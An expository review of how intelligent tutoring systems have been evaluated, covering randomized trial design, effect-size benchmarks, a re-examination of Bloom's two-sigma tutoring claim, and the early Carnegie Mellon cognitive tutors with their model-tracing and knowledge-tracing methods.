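# Trials of Intelligent Tutoring Systems and the Judging of AI by Human Outcomes

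## What a tutoring trial measures

An intelligent tutoring system is software that follows a student's work step by step, estimates what the student knows, and chooses hints and problems accordingly. Researchers have built such systems since about 1970, many of them for mathematics, physics and programming. Since the 1980s they have also tested them by giving the software to some students and something else to comparable students, then giving everyone the same test at the end. These trials represent some forty years of attempts to measure how a helpful program affects the people who use it. Developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT have mostly graded the assistant's replies instead.

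### Drill programs, tutors and chatbots

The most practical definition of an intelligent tutoring system is based on what the software does. In *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* (2006), VanLehn describes tutoring programs as a pair of loops. The outer loop runs once per task and selects the next problem. The inner loop runs once per step within a task. To solve 2.3x − 19.01 = 23.44, a student might type 2.3x = 23.44 + 19.01, then 2.3x = 42.45, then x = 18.46, and each line is a step. A program with an inner loop can check each line, offer a hint on the next one, and respond to a particular mistake (a student who types 18.45 has probably rounded wrongly). VanLehn reserves the name "intelligent tutoring system" for programs with an inner loop. Drill software doesn't have one. It sets a task, marks the answer and moves on. Feurzeig and Papert wrote in *CAI Problems and Prospects* (1969) that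 a computer in that role need not be intelligent, "only useful".

The program also uses the steps to build a student model, its stored record of what a student can do. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor, which VanLehn called the most widely used system of its day, estimates the student's mastery of each small piece of knowledge that its problems require. It might then select a problem that requires many pieces the student has mastered and just two that she has not. None of this guarantees learning. VanLehn notes that some students guess rapidly until the program marks a step correct.

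Drill programs reached classrooms in the 1960s. They presented short blocks of material, asked frequent questions and gave immediate feedback (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016, *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*). *AI in CAI* (Carbonell, 1970) described SCHOLAR, a program that quizzed students on South American geography and answered their questions using a network of linked facts, whereas earlier programs followed a script. In 1984 John Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon University introduced a tutor for the programming language LISP, the first in the best-studied family of these systems. Tutors built on large language models, such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo, appeared from 2023 onward.

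A chatbot can discuss any step of any problem in fluent prose, which no hand-built tutor could do. But it has no student model and no rule against giving away the answer unless a developer adds them, and often nobody does. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) coded 88 studies of language-model tutoring and found an explicit estimate of the learner's state in only 20. In 14 of those, the estimate affected what the tutor did next. The definition above, strictly applied, would exclude most of the systems now called AI tutors.

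### Scoring the reply or testing the student

Response quality is how good a system's output is in itself, as scored by a benchmark, an expert or a user. *Elmes* (2026) classifies the usual ways of measuring it. Benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K test factual knowledge and mathematical reasoning against known answers. On the website Chatbot Arena, members of the public compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Other evaluations use a strong language model as the judge, which is cheap, though such judges tend to favor longer answers and answers they generated themselves. Education researchers add rubrics for teaching quality, partly because a model can win an overall vote while doing badly on something teachers care about, such as emotional support.

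*Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) compares how expert tutors, novice tutors and several language models replied to the same student mistakes. It scores each reply against the average for that moment in the conversation. Experts scored above the average and novices clearly below it. The better language models came close to the experts, while a weaker one, Phi-3, scored near the novices. These scores rate the replies and don't measure what a student would know a week after reading them.

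The human outcome is what people know, can do or experience after using a system, compared with what would have happened without it. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) illustrates well the difference between this outcome and the help a system gives. If a developer instructs a chatbot to make students reason for themselves, the help they receive may change, but that change alone wouldn't show whether they learn more.

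Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson (1997), in *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, complained that tutoring researchers judged their programs by the standards of artificial intelligence, meaning how much student behavior a program could interpret and respond to, and neglected how well the programs taught. At each of the field's two most recent international conferences at the time, in 1992 and 1996, a quarter of the ordinary papers reported any kind of empirical evaluation, and about 2.5% compared students who used the software with students who learned some other way.

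The literature on language-model tutors shows a similar pattern. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 76 offered at least some evidence of teaching quality, 10 measured learning in real people, and one tested delayed retention or transfer to new material. They rightly warn against treating these shares as failure rates, since a paper about simulated students, for example, may never claim to show learning. But even among the 62 studies whose tutor followed an explicit teaching policy, only 10 measured what anyone learned. The rest in effect use reply scores as a surrogate measure, a quick measurement that substitutes for the outcome that matters.

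### How researchers build the comparison

Nobody can observe the same student both with and without a tutor, so a trial needs a second group to show what would have happened without one. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a trial with 211 undergraduates. The experimenters randomly split the students between two computer labs and drew lots to decide which lab could use generative AI. The students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay about it. They all then took a test without AI or notes. About a week later, they took another test and wrote another essay, again without help.

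Assigning students by lottery makes the groups comparable. If students chose for themselves, the AI group might be keener or more pressed for time than the others, and the test results would reflect that difference along with any effect of the AI. The What Works Clearinghouse (2022), which reviews education research for the US Department of Education, asks in its handbook that chance alone decide each student's group and that every student have some probability of being assigned to each group. It will not review a study that only tests one group before and after, because students change over a term whatever software they use. It also checks attrition, the loss of participants before the final test. If struggling students drop out of one group but stay in the other, the groups are no longer comparable.

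School trials seldom randomize individual students, because a teacher cannot easily run two versions of a lesson in one room and students share materials with friends. Researchers instead use cluster randomization, randomly assigning whole classes, grades or schools. This makes the results less precise, because students in one class share a teacher and tend to score alike. If each class has m students and a fraction ρ of the variation in scores lies between classes, the effective sample size is the number of students divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With classes of 25 and ρ = 0.2, the divisor is 5.8, so 1,000 students provide about as much information as 172 assigned individually. The What Works Clearinghouse rejects a study with only one school in each group, however many students attend, because no analysis can separate the effect of the program from that of the school.

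A trial's result depends as much on what the comparison group does as on what the tutored group does. Under business as usual, the comparison students get whatever they would have had without the trial. Some trials use a harder test and compare the tutor with another form of help, such as written hints or a human tutor. The difference in these trials can be small even when the tutor is much better than no help. Business as usual also changes over time. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, illustrates this with two preschool programs. In early evaluations of Perry Preschool, nearly all the comparison children stayed at home with their guardians. By the time of the Head Start Impact Study, most comparison children attended some other center, which is one reason the measured effect of Head Start is smaller. The same problem arises in a 2026 tutoring trial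 if the comparison students have a chatbot on their phones.

Not everyone who gets a tool uses it. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, about 70% of the students who could use AI did so. Dropping the rest from the analysis would undo the random assignment, because people who take up an offer differ from people who ignore it. Trials therefore usually estimate the intent-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being assigned a tool, including on those who hardly used it. This can be much smaller than the effect of receiving the help. Kraft cites a trial of intensive human tutoring in Chicago high schools in which the offer raised mathematics scores by 0.13 standard deviations, while the estimate for students who actually received the tutoring was 0.23. A school district considering a program should probably care more about the lower number, because buying the program only lets it offer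 students the help.

What a trial measures also depends on the test. Graders in the undergraduate experiment gave higher marks to the essays that students wrote with AI available, but a detector also flagged much more of that text as machine-written, so the marks are weak evidence of what the students had learned. Contractor and Reyes base their conclusions about learning on tests that students take without the tool they used to learn. On the immediate test, the AI group averaged 7.2 percentage points more than the comparison group's 56.3%. A week later, the lead was 3.9 points over 50.0%. Some fading of this kind is common, and a trial that stops at the immediate test will miss it.

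Tests also differ in breadth. A narrow test covers the material just taught, while a broad test is a general exam, such as a state or standardized test. Gains are usually larger on narrow tests. This may be legitimate, since a course on probability should raise scores on a probability test. A larger gain is a problem when the test favors one group for reasons other than learning, for instance by reusing reading passages that only the tutored students have seen. The What Works Clearinghouse calls such a test "overaligned" and disregards its results.

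### Reading an effect size

Trials use different tests with different scales, so researchers convert their results to a common unit. The effect size is the difference between the two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. Suppose tutored students average 60 on a test, comparison students average 56, and the SD is 20. Then

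effect size = (60 − 56) / 20 = 0.2 SD.

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.2 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to the 58th.

An effect size depends on which SD the difference in scores is divided by. The Chicago tutoring estimate is 0.23 using the SD of the comparison group, whose students were fairly similar to one another, but 0.19 using the national SD. In the undergraduate experiment, the lead in percentage points fell by nearly half over the week, but the effect size fell only from 0.28 to 0.21 SD because scores on the later test were less spread out. Chance also affects the estimate, by more than a single figure suggests. The What Works Clearinghouse gives the example of a trial with 80 students, an effect size of 0.40 and a standard error of 0.22. The 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.8.

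For decades researchers judged effect sizes by the labels of the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who called 0.2 SD small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Kraft points out that Cohen based these labels on a handful of tightly controlled laboratory experiments, mostly on undergraduates, and recommended them only where nothing better existed. To replace them, Kraft collected 1,942 effect sizes on standardized achievement tests from 747 randomized trials of education programs, from preschool through high school. The median was 0.10 SD. He proposes calling anything below 0.05 small, 0.05 to just under 0.20 medium, and 0.20 or more large.

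| Effect size (SD) | Where a middling student ends up | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 51st percentile | Kraft's median for trials with more than 2,000 students |
| 0.10 | 54th | Kraft's median for all trials, and for broad tests alone |
| 0.17 | 57th | Kraft's median for narrow tests |
| 0.24 | 59th | Kraft's median for trials with 100 students or fewer |
| 0.40 | 66th | Roughly the most that students gain in a year by fifth grade |

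A threshold of 0.20 SD for a "large" effect is reasonable given how often programs achieve nothing. About a quarter of the estimates were zero or negative, and Kraft (2023), in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, put the share below 0.05 SD at 36%. Including unpublished failures would presumably raise that share. The gap in effect sizes between small and large trials exists partly because successes are more likely to be published, and partly because intensive, expensive programs tend to be tested in small trials. Kraft would call even 0.10 or 0.15 SD impressive in a large preregistered trial with a broad test.

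News reports often convert effect sizes into "months of learning", but the conversion depends on the student's age because young children progress much faster than teenagers on these scales. By Kraft's figures, 0.20 SD in mathematics is less than two months of progress for a second grader and more than seven for a ninth grader.

Kraft's benchmark suits school programs evaluated with standardized tests. It suits an experiment like Contractor and Reyes's less well, because they tested college students after a single study session, using a short test written for the study. Their result of 0.28 SD is therefore not evidence that a chatbot beats most school reforms. The benchmark does show how unusual the field's most famous result is. In 1984, Benjamin Bloom attributed a gain of two standard deviations, or "two sigma", to one-to-one tutoring, which is twenty times Kraft's median.

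## Bloom's two-sigma claim and the two dissertations behind it

Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago, claimed in his essay "The 2 Sigma Problem" that tutoring could lift a student from the 50th to the 98th percentile. He wrote that tutoring offered "the best learning conditions we can devise" and concluded that most students could learn far more than they usually did. No school system could afford a tutor for every child, so the problem in his title was to find cheaper methods that were nearly as effective. *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (von Hippel, 2024), which re-examines the evidence behind the essay, reports that it had almost 5,000 citations by 2023.

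The essay's famous chart shows three bell curves, with the tutored students far to the right. Bloom drew the curves by hand to illustrate a two-sigma gain and did not fit them to data. The two-sigma gain appears in a table of teaching methods, where tutoring ranks first at 2.00 SD. Bloom said he had adapted the table from a paper that Herb Walberg of the University of Illinois at Chicago had published a month earlier, but Walberg's value for tutoring was 0.40. Bloom's table also includes that value, further down, labeled "peer and cross-age remedial tutoring". His 2.00 came from the dissertations of two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke.

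Von Hippel finds the relabeling puzzling, but Bloom may have had a reason for it. The largest review of the time, by Cohen, Kulik and Kulik (1982), covered 65 studies. Kulik and Fletcher describe these as studies of peer tutoring and give their average as 0.40, the same as Walberg's figure. *Cross-Age Tutoring*, a later review, also describes the tutors in those studies as schoolchildren. Bloom could fairly treat tutoring by children as different from tutoring by trained adults, but later evidence gives the distinction little support. *Efficacy of a Computer Tutor that Models Expert Human Tutors* (Olney, D'Mello and colleagues, 2025) compared the averages from several meta-analyses and found a median effect of 0.40 SD for child tutors and 0.38 SD for adults.

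### What Anania and Burke did

Across six small experiments, Anania and Burke randomly assigned students in grades 4, 5 and 8 to one of three kinds of teaching for three weeks. The fourth and fifth graders studied probability, and the eighth graders studied cartography. Anania and Burke picked these topics because the students didn't already know them.

One group had ordinary whole-class lessons. Another also learned in a class, but through mastery learning, in which students move on only after showing command of the current topic. Anyone who scored below a set threshold on the end-of-unit quiz got feedback and correction, then a new quiz. The tutored students learned everything from a tutor instead of in class, and took the same kind of quizzes with the same cycle of correction and retesting.

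| | Whole class | Mastery learning | Tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students per instructor | A full class | A full class | Three (one in a single experiment) |
| End-of-unit quizzes | One quiz | Correction and a new quiz for low scorers | Correction and a new quiz for low scorers |
| Score needed to move on | None | 80% | 80% or 90%, by different accounts |
| Special training for instructors | No | No | Yes |
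| Final test, compared with whole class | n/a | About 1.1 SD higher | About 2 SD higher |

The group sizes come from VanLehn, who reread the dissertations for a 2011 review; the blog Isegoria reproduces the passage. Only one of the six experiments, Anania's third, gave each student their own tutor, and it produced an effect of 1.95 SD. In the other five, each tutor worked daily with three students, and the effects were also close to 2.0. The two-sigma figure for one-to-one tutoring therefore comes mostly from groups of three, and the experiments give no sign that individual sessions worked better.

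Bloom's tutors were undergraduates majoring in education, though people who cite him have often assumed they were exceptional experts. Burke met with his tutors every day for a week before teaching began. He taught them to go step by step, ask leading questions, give plenty of examples and praise progress generously. He wrote that "perhaps the most important part" was learning to handle feedback and correction. The instructors in the other two groups got no such preparation. Burke also estimated that the tutored students had about an hour more instruction a week than the whole-class group.

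Bloom knew about the extra quizzes but played them down, writing that "the need for corrective work under tutoring is very small". This is inconsistent with Anania's records, in which her tutored students scored 11 percentage points higher on the retest than on the original quiz in the first week, 20 points higher in the second and 30 in the third. People learn from taking tests, especially when someone then explains what they got wrong, and psychologists now call this kind of benefit the testing effect.

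### Dividing up the two sigmas

The mastery-learning group makes it possible to estimate how much of the gain came from the quizzes and corrections. Von Hippel's arithmetic is simple:

2.0 SD (tutoring with mastery learning) − 1.1 SD (mastery learning) = 0.9 SD.

Other readers of the dissertations divide the effect similarly. Kulik and Fletcher attribute 1.2 SD to mastery learning and 0.8 to the tutors. Olney and colleagues use the average effects in both dissertations and divide a total of 1.91 SD into 1.06 for mastery learning and 0.85 for the tutors.

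The subtraction gives what a tutor adds for students who already get the quizzes and corrections. It would equal the effect of tutoring alone only if the two kinds of help did not overlap, and they probably do, since tutors constantly correct mistakes. Tutoring alone might therefore have an effect larger than 0.9 SD. A fourth group, with tutors but no mastery quizzes, would have settled this, but neither dissertation had one. The 0.9 SD could also overstate the effect of tutoring, because it includes whatever the tutors' training contributed, and ordinary teachers with the same training might have got better results too.

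VanLehn also objected that the tutored students were held to a higher standard. By his reading of Anania's dissertation, they had to score 90% to move on, while the mastery-learning classes needed only 80%. He argued that this difference alone could account for the tutored students' advantage over the mastery-learning group. Von Hippel instead reports a threshold of 80% for Anania's tutored students and 90% for Burke's.

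It is also unclear whether ten points would matter much. Olney and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of mastery learning in which raising the criterion from 80% to 90% made almost no difference. Nintil's *On Bloom's two sigma problem*, a review of this literature, describes a 1990 meta-analysis by Kulik and colleagues in which stricter criteria were associated with larger gains. The clearest jump was between studies that required 81–90% and studies that required more, and a 90% threshold falls on that boundary. Nobody in Chicago varied the threshold while keeping everything else the same. VanLehn's explanation is possible, but it would have to account for nearly a whole standard deviation, which seems like a lot for a ten-point difference in the threshold.

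The choice of test matters more than the threshold. Students began with almost no knowledge of probability or mapmaking, and three weeks later they took a narrow test on that material. Cohen, Kulik and Kulik found that tutoring raised scores by 0.84 SD on narrow tests written by the researchers and by 0.27 on standardized ones. The 0.9 SD left over for Bloom's tutors is therefore ordinary for a narrow test. It is somewhat higher than the effect in a more recent trial, in which Olney and colleagues gave 34 tenth graders weekly biology sessions on top of their classes. Human tutors who knew the subject but had no special skill in tutoring raised scores by 0.66 SD immediately afterward, and by 0.39 on tests a week or two later. The researchers wrote about two thirds of the test items.

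The mastery-learning part of the gain depends even more on the test. In the 1990 meta-analysis, as Nintil reports it, mastery learning raised scores by about 0.5 SD on tests written by teachers or experimenters, but by 0.08 SD on standardized tests. Adding this 0.08 to the 0.27 for tutoring suggests that Bloom's combination of the two might raise scores on a broad test by about a third of a standard deviation. This is a rough guess because the two averages come from different sets of studies, but it is much closer than two sigma to what later trials found.

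Von Hippel expected to be unimpressed by Anania's and Burke's 40-year-old dissertations but ended up admiring their designs. He accepts that the two-sigma difference was real. But no one has replicated it, and Bloom made a general claim about tutoring from a result that came from several methods combined and was measured on a narrow test.

### What other trials of human tutoring found

Two-sigma effects are rare elsewhere. Of the 65 studies that Cohen, Kulik and Kulik reviewed, only a 1972 dissertation, in which 32 students had tutors, found an effect that large. Von Hippel gives the average across the 65 studies as 0.33 SD. Kulik and Fletcher give 0.40, a figure with some authority because Kulik co-wrote both reviews. Either average is at most a fifth of Bloom's effect.

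The highest of the later averages, 0.79 SD, comes from VanLehn's (2011) *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, which pooled ten comparisons between human tutoring and no tutoring. One of the ten was Anania's one-to-one experiment, from a 1981 dissertation, and without it the average falls to 0.68, according to Kulik and Fletcher.

Economists and education researchers have since assembled much larger sets of randomized trials. In 2020, Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan reported an average effect of 0.37 SD across 96 studies, none of which found a two-sigma effect. Many articles still quote the 0.37 figure. The published version, *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2024), covers 89 trials and reports a lower average of 0.288 SD, with similar results for reading and mathematics. According to a summary by EdCentral, the published review excluded tests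 written by a program's own researchers or developers, which may explain part of the drop.

### Smaller effects in larger programs

After the COVID-19 pandemic, American schools expanded tutoring quickly to make up for lost learning. The reviews they relied on consisted mostly of small trials. In *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale*, Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024) collected 265 randomized trials and found an average effect of 0.42 SD. The effect was smaller in larger programs, averaging 0.55 SD in those that tutored fewer than 100 students, 0.32 for 100 to 399, 0.25 for 400 to 999, and 0.14 for 1,000 or more.

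Among American programs judged by standardized tests, the estimates for the two largest program sizes were 0.21 and 0.16 SD. These are still good results by the standards of school programs, but they are uncertain because only nine trials in the whole collection covered programs with at least 1,000 tutored students.

Several large post-pandemic programs have done worse than that. Their evaluations did not randomize students, so they are weaker evidence than trials, but their results agree fairly well. Nashville's public schools hired their own teachers as tutors and reached more than 4,000 students. Reading scores rose by 0.09 SD, but mathematics scores did not rise. Tutoring and small-group teaching for over 12,000 students in eight American districts produced no statistically significant gain. The UK's national tutoring program raised primary students' scores by 0.06 SD in mathematics and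 0.03 SD in English, with no effect for older students. In the Australian state of Victoria, auditors found no significant effect.

The decline is partly due to larger programs offering less individual tutoring. Programs with more than 1,000 students planned an average of 27 hours per student, compared with 39 hours in programs with 100 to 399 students, and were less likely to offer one-to-one tutoring. Kraft and colleagues estimate that differences like these account for roughly 30% of the relationship between size and effect. Small programs also tend to serve more students who have the most to gain. Some of the pattern may also arise because disappointing trials are harder to publish. Peer-reviewed studies reported average effects of 0.45 SD, compared with 0.22 SD in other reports, although other checks for publication bias found little sign of it.

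Two programs in Chicago show how much the effect of tutoring depends on the details of the program. Between 2008 and 2012, four large school districts, including Chicago, bought private tutoring for disadvantaged students at $1,100 to $2,000 each. Students got about half an hour with a tutor per week, often in groups, outside school hours. Only Chicago saw any gain, of 0.06 SD. Some of the city's most disadvantaged high schools later brought in Saga Education, whose tutors had 100 hours of training and met two students at a time for 45 minutes every school day. Saga's program cost $3,500 to $4,300 per student a year and, in the evaluation von Hippel cites, raised mathematics scores by 0.16 to 0.37 SD.

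School staff don't seem to notice effects this small. The National Student Support Accelerator's *Five Years of Tutoring Research* cites a federal survey in which 42% of public schools offered intensive tutoring in 2024–25, and 91% of those schools rated it at least moderately effective. Some may well have had excellent programs, but such uniformly high ratings are hard to reconcile with results that range from zero to a third of a standard deviation.

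### Whether the case for tutoring needed Bloom

Von Hippel's article started an argument about how much this history matters. Frederick Hess, an education writer, used it in a *Forbes* column to suggest that "suspect science" had helped drive the tutoring boom. Several academics objected. According to Hess's *Academics and the People Who Don't Read Them*, they complained that Bloom's essay was 40 years old, that newer research had found real but smaller benefits, and that it was misleading to keep attacking the old number.

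Matthew Steinberg, research director of Accelerate, which works to expand effective tutoring, made the same case in Education Next's *To Address Pandemic Learning Loss, Evidence Points to Tutoring*. He called Bloom's figure "a vast overstatement" and based his argument on the 0.29 SD effect from Nickow and colleagues' trials. That effect is larger than those of smaller classes (0.13 to 0.20 SD) and summer school (0.08 to 0.09 SD).

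The researchers are right about their own reasoning. Kraft and colleagues, who had themselves called for more tutoring, say that meta-analyses with average effects of 0.3 to 0.4 SD persuaded them and others. Steinberg's argument is weakest where it compares tutoring with other programs. If large tutoring programs achieve 0.16 to 0.21 SD, they are no longer clearly ahead of smaller classes. Tutoring may still be better value for money, but to show that, both Bloom's critics and his defenders would need to compare the effects and costs of programs of similar size.

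Hess replied to the academics that most people who run schools or fund education technology had not read the newer research, but had picked up the two-sigma claim from conferences and conversations with vendors.

### A target for software

Developers of tutoring software adopted Bloom's number early. His essay asked for an affordable substitute for a tutor, and a computer program was an obvious candidate. *Meta-Evaluation of Four Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Shute, 1991) described the field as promising more effective learning and high performance for most students, and linked both promises to Bloom's problem. In 2001 Albert Corbett of Carnegie Mellon University, who had helped build the Cognitive Tutors, claimed that such programs were "solving the two sigma problem".

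The two-sigma figure also distorted comparisons between software and people. VanLehn described a common belief in the field that human tutors were worth about 2 SD, intelligent tutoring systems about 1 and simpler programs about 0.3. This made even a very good program look half as effective as a person. VanLehn's own average for human tutors was 0.79 SD, which removed most of the gap.

Funders and technology executives kept using Bloom's two-sigma figure. The Gates Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg organization set a goal of "at least a two standard deviation improvement" in a joint effort to improve mathematics learning. In May 2023 Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, promoted Khanmigo in a talk called "The Two Sigma Solution", which reproduced Bloom's hand-drawn curves. The investor Marc Andreessen said on a podcast in February 2024 that one-on-one tutoring "reliably yields" two-sigma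 gains.

Von Hippel proposed a third of a standard deviation as a more sensible goal for AI tutors, if they could reach it cheaply, with many students and on a broad test. When he wrote in spring 2024, nobody had yet published evidence of how chatbot tutoring affected students' learning.

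## The first cognitive tutors, 1984 to 1997

The Cognitive Tutors, which Albert Corbett later presented as an answer to Bloom's problem, began as a test of a psychological theory. The theory was ACT*, a general account of how people acquire skills, which John Anderson had set out in a 1983 book. His group at Carnegie Mellon reasoned that if the theory was right, they should be able to teach with it. In *Cognitive Tutors*, a review of the ten years that followed, Anderson, Corbett and colleagues (1995) write that their first aim was to learn about skill acquisition and that practical classroom results came second.

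### How the software follows a student

ACT* distinguishes facts that a person can state, such as the side-angle-side theorem in geometry, from the ability to use them in a proof. Students can learn the theorem by hearing it, but they learn to use it only by solving problems. The theory describes this ability as a large set of production rules, each a small if-then instruction. *Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) gives an example from algebra: if the goal is to find X and the equation looks like aX = b, then divide both sides by a.

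A cognitive tutor contains enough of these rules to solve its own exercises in the ways students are expected to solve them. The programming tutor had several hundred. At each step, the program works out which rules could apply and compares the student's action with the actions they would produce. Anderson's group called this model tracing. If the action matches a rule, the program does not interrupt. The designers also wrote "buggy" rules that reproduce common mistakes, such as swapping the x and y coordinates on a graph. When an action matches a buggy rule, the program can explain the mistake. When it matches no rule, the program only marks it as wrong. A student who asks for help gets a reminder of the current goal, then general advice, then usually the exact step to take.

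In one LISP exercise, students had to write a function that listed the whole numbers from 1 up to a given value by counting down. If a student started the counter at 1, which would have been right for counting up, the program responded that the starting value had to depend on the function's input. If it could not determine which of two things a student was trying to do, it showed the student a menu to choose from. The original tutor checked code almost symbol by symbol and required a correction before the student could go on. After three errors of the same type, or two that it could not recognize, it supplied the next step.

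The obvious weakness is that a student may find a good solution that nobody wrote rules for. Some later versions let students finish their programs in their own way and then ran any unrecognized solution on test cases, so Anderson and colleagues could check how often this happened. Only about 5% of the unrecognized solutions worked. That is reassuring for short LISP exercises, which have few sensible solutions, but good answers not covered by the rules would be a much bigger problem for essays.

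### Estimating what the student knows

Model tracing follows a student through a single problem. To choose the next problem, the LISP tutor also used knowledge tracing, which updates the probability that the student has learned each rule. The method assumes that a student either has or hasn't learned a rule, and never forgets it. It needs four numbers per rule, which the researchers estimated from the records of earlier students:

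- the prior, L, is the probability that the student already knows the rule before using it in the tutor
- the slip rate, S, is the chance of a mistake by a student who knows the rule
- the guess rate, G, is the chance of a correct step by a student who doesn't
- the learning rate, T, is the chance of learning the rule at each opportunity to use it.

After each step, the program revises L using Bayes' theorem:

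after a correct step, L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

after a mistake, L′ = L·S / [L·S + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

It then allows for the chance that the student learned the rule just now:

new L = L′ + (1 − L′)T.

Suppose L = 0.3, S = 0.1, G = 0.2 and T = 0.15. After one correct step, L′ = 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14) = 0.66, and the learning term raises this to 0.71. A second correct step raises the estimate to 0.93 and a third to 0.99. The tutor treated a rule as mastered at 0.95, so three correct steps are enough. If the student made a mistake on the third step instead, the estimate would fall from 0.93 to 0.68, and the tutor would set more practice.

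The 0.99 is the program's own estimate of learning, inferred from the student's work inside the program. The tutor used such estimates, not tests, to decide who had mastered a rule. Corbett and Anderson (1992), in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, checked the estimates against a quiz. Students who needed more exercises to reach 0.95 tended to do worse on the quiz, so 0.95 did not mean the same thing for every student. The correlation between exercises needed and quiz performance was −0.52, and it was still −0.44 in a second study of 25 students, after the researchers had revised the model.

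One possible reason was that the program used the same four numbers for fast and slow learners, and so declared mastery too early for the slow ones. Corbett's group later adjusted the numbers for each student. The predictions improved but were still too high. On three tests, the model predicted average scores of 94%, 89% and 86%, while students averaged 88%, 81% and 81%. Follow-up studies found the largest overestimates among students with weak factual knowledge of LISP. Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto concluded that some students had learned rules that worked on the tutor's exercises but not on a test.

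Practice to mastery did seem to help. In the same study, 56% of the students who worked until the program judged them ready scored at least 90% on the tests, compared with 24% of a group who did only the 38 required problems. The mastery students did an average of 29 extra problems, so this comparison doesn't show how much the program's choice of problems helped beyond the extra practice. *StanBKT* (2026), a paper on better ways to estimate the basic model's parameters, still uses the same prior, slip, guess and learning rates, and adds a probability of forgetting.

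### Testing the LISP tutor

In the fall of 1984, Anderson's group taught a short LISP course at Carnegie Mellon. All the students attended lectures and did the same exercises, some with the LISP tutor and some in an ordinary programming environment. The tutored students took 30% less time and scored 43% better on the final test, a lead of one standard deviation. Shute describes another early comparison that included human tutors. Students finished the exercises in 11.4 hours with a human tutor, 15.0 hours with the LISP tutor and 26.5 hours alone, and the three groups did equally well on the tests. The software saved about three quarters as much time as a human tutor did.

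The group's best-known result, equal proficiency in a third of the time, comes from a later laboratory study of four versions of the tutor. The standard version corrected errors immediately. A second only flagged them, and a third gave help only on request. The fourth gave no advice, but students could ask whether their solution was correct. All the students attempted the same exercises. Those without advice took about three times as long as those with immediate correction and averaged 43% on the tests, compared with 55% to 58% in the other groups.

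Anderson and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the exercises that the unaided students never solved, about a quarter of the total. They suggest that those students might have caught up given enough time. The benefit of the tutor was mostly speed. They write in their summary that students reached the same level as under "conventional instruction" in a third of the time, but the comparison students in this study worked through a text and exercises by themselves. They suspected, but did not test, that an ordinary class would have been slower still because it would be less well organized.

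Another LISP experiment shows the risk of judging help by how well people work while they have it. Some students got an explanation with each error message, and others were told only that they had made an error. During practice, students who got explanations made errors 15% of the time, compared with 22% for the others, and fixed 65% of their errors at the first attempt, compared with 38%. But they scored 90% on a quiz right afterward and 76% on the final exam, while the others scored 91% and 80%. Neither difference in test scores was statistically significant. However, after a first version of the geometry tutor's messages showed no lasting benefit, Jean McKendree rewrote them to address specific gaps in students' knowledge, and the new messages raised final achievement.

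### Geometry, and a failure in algebra

The school trials were less consistent. In the main test of the geometry tutor, in 1986–87, Anderson's group compared classes with and without the tutor under the same teacher. They fitted an equation to scores on a paper test of proof skills, marked out of 80:

score = 35 + 7.5 × (last year's algebra grade, from 1 for a D to 4 for an A) + 14 if the student had a machine alone, or + 4 if two students shared one.

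The 14 points were more than one standard deviation. The students who shared computers had the same software and the same teacher, but their four-point lead was small enough to be due to chance. They had to share because the school had too few computers, and an outside observer reported that students fought over access to them.

A newer geometry tutor produced another gain of one standard deviation, but only for a teacher who had worked closely with the researchers. That teacher's students averaged just over five correct proofs out of eight with the tutor and just over three without it. Other teachers' students averaged just over three with or without it. Novelty alone can't explain the gain, since the computers were equally new to the other teachers' classes. Anderson and colleagues admitted that they had never had a positive classroom result without teachers who had spent a lot of time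 on the project. Later research suggested that teachers needed about a year to become comfortable with the software.

In 1987–88, classes that used an algebra tutor did no better than classes that did not. This trial is the clearest example of why the group said early evaluations "usually, but not always" showed gains. Anderson and colleagues mainly blamed the screen layout. Students manipulated equations in a system of boxes, and it was not obvious how to turn that into the line-by-line algebra required on the paper test. They also noted that some students were learning the material well enough without help, while others often missed class. These explanations are sensible, but the researchers arrived at them after seeing the result. The group then built a tutor for algebra word problems that did well in the laboratory, but never tested it in a classroom.

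### The Pittsburgh algebra study

For the next attempt, teachers in the Pittsburgh public schools wrote a ninth-grade algebra curriculum around practical problems while the Carnegie Mellon group built a tutor, PAT, to go with it. In a typical problem, a student compared the prices of two truck rental companies using a table, a graph and equations. In *Intelligent Tutoring Goes To School in the Big City*, Koedinger, Anderson and colleagues (1997) evaluated the curriculum and tutor together in three high schools during the 1993–94 school year.

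The new course had 470 students in 20 classes, with 10 teachers. The comparison group had 120 students in five traditional algebra classes, with three teachers and no software. Two "scholars" classes, with 35 students whom the schools had selected for past success, served as a more demanding comparison. At the end of the year, students took two standardized tests and two tests the researchers had designed around the goals of the new course. In one of the researchers' tests, students solved practical problems, and in the other they translated between words, graphs and equations.

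| Test | Ordinary classes | New course with tutor | Scholars classes | Lead of new course over ordinary classes (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa algebra aptitude (standardized) | 46% | 52% | 68% | 0.3 |
| Selected SAT mathematics questions (standardized) | 27% | 32% | 42% | 0.3 |
| Practical problems (researchers' test) | 22% | 39% | 38% | 0.7 |
| Words, graphs and equations (researchers' test) | 15% | 37% | 12% | 1.2 |

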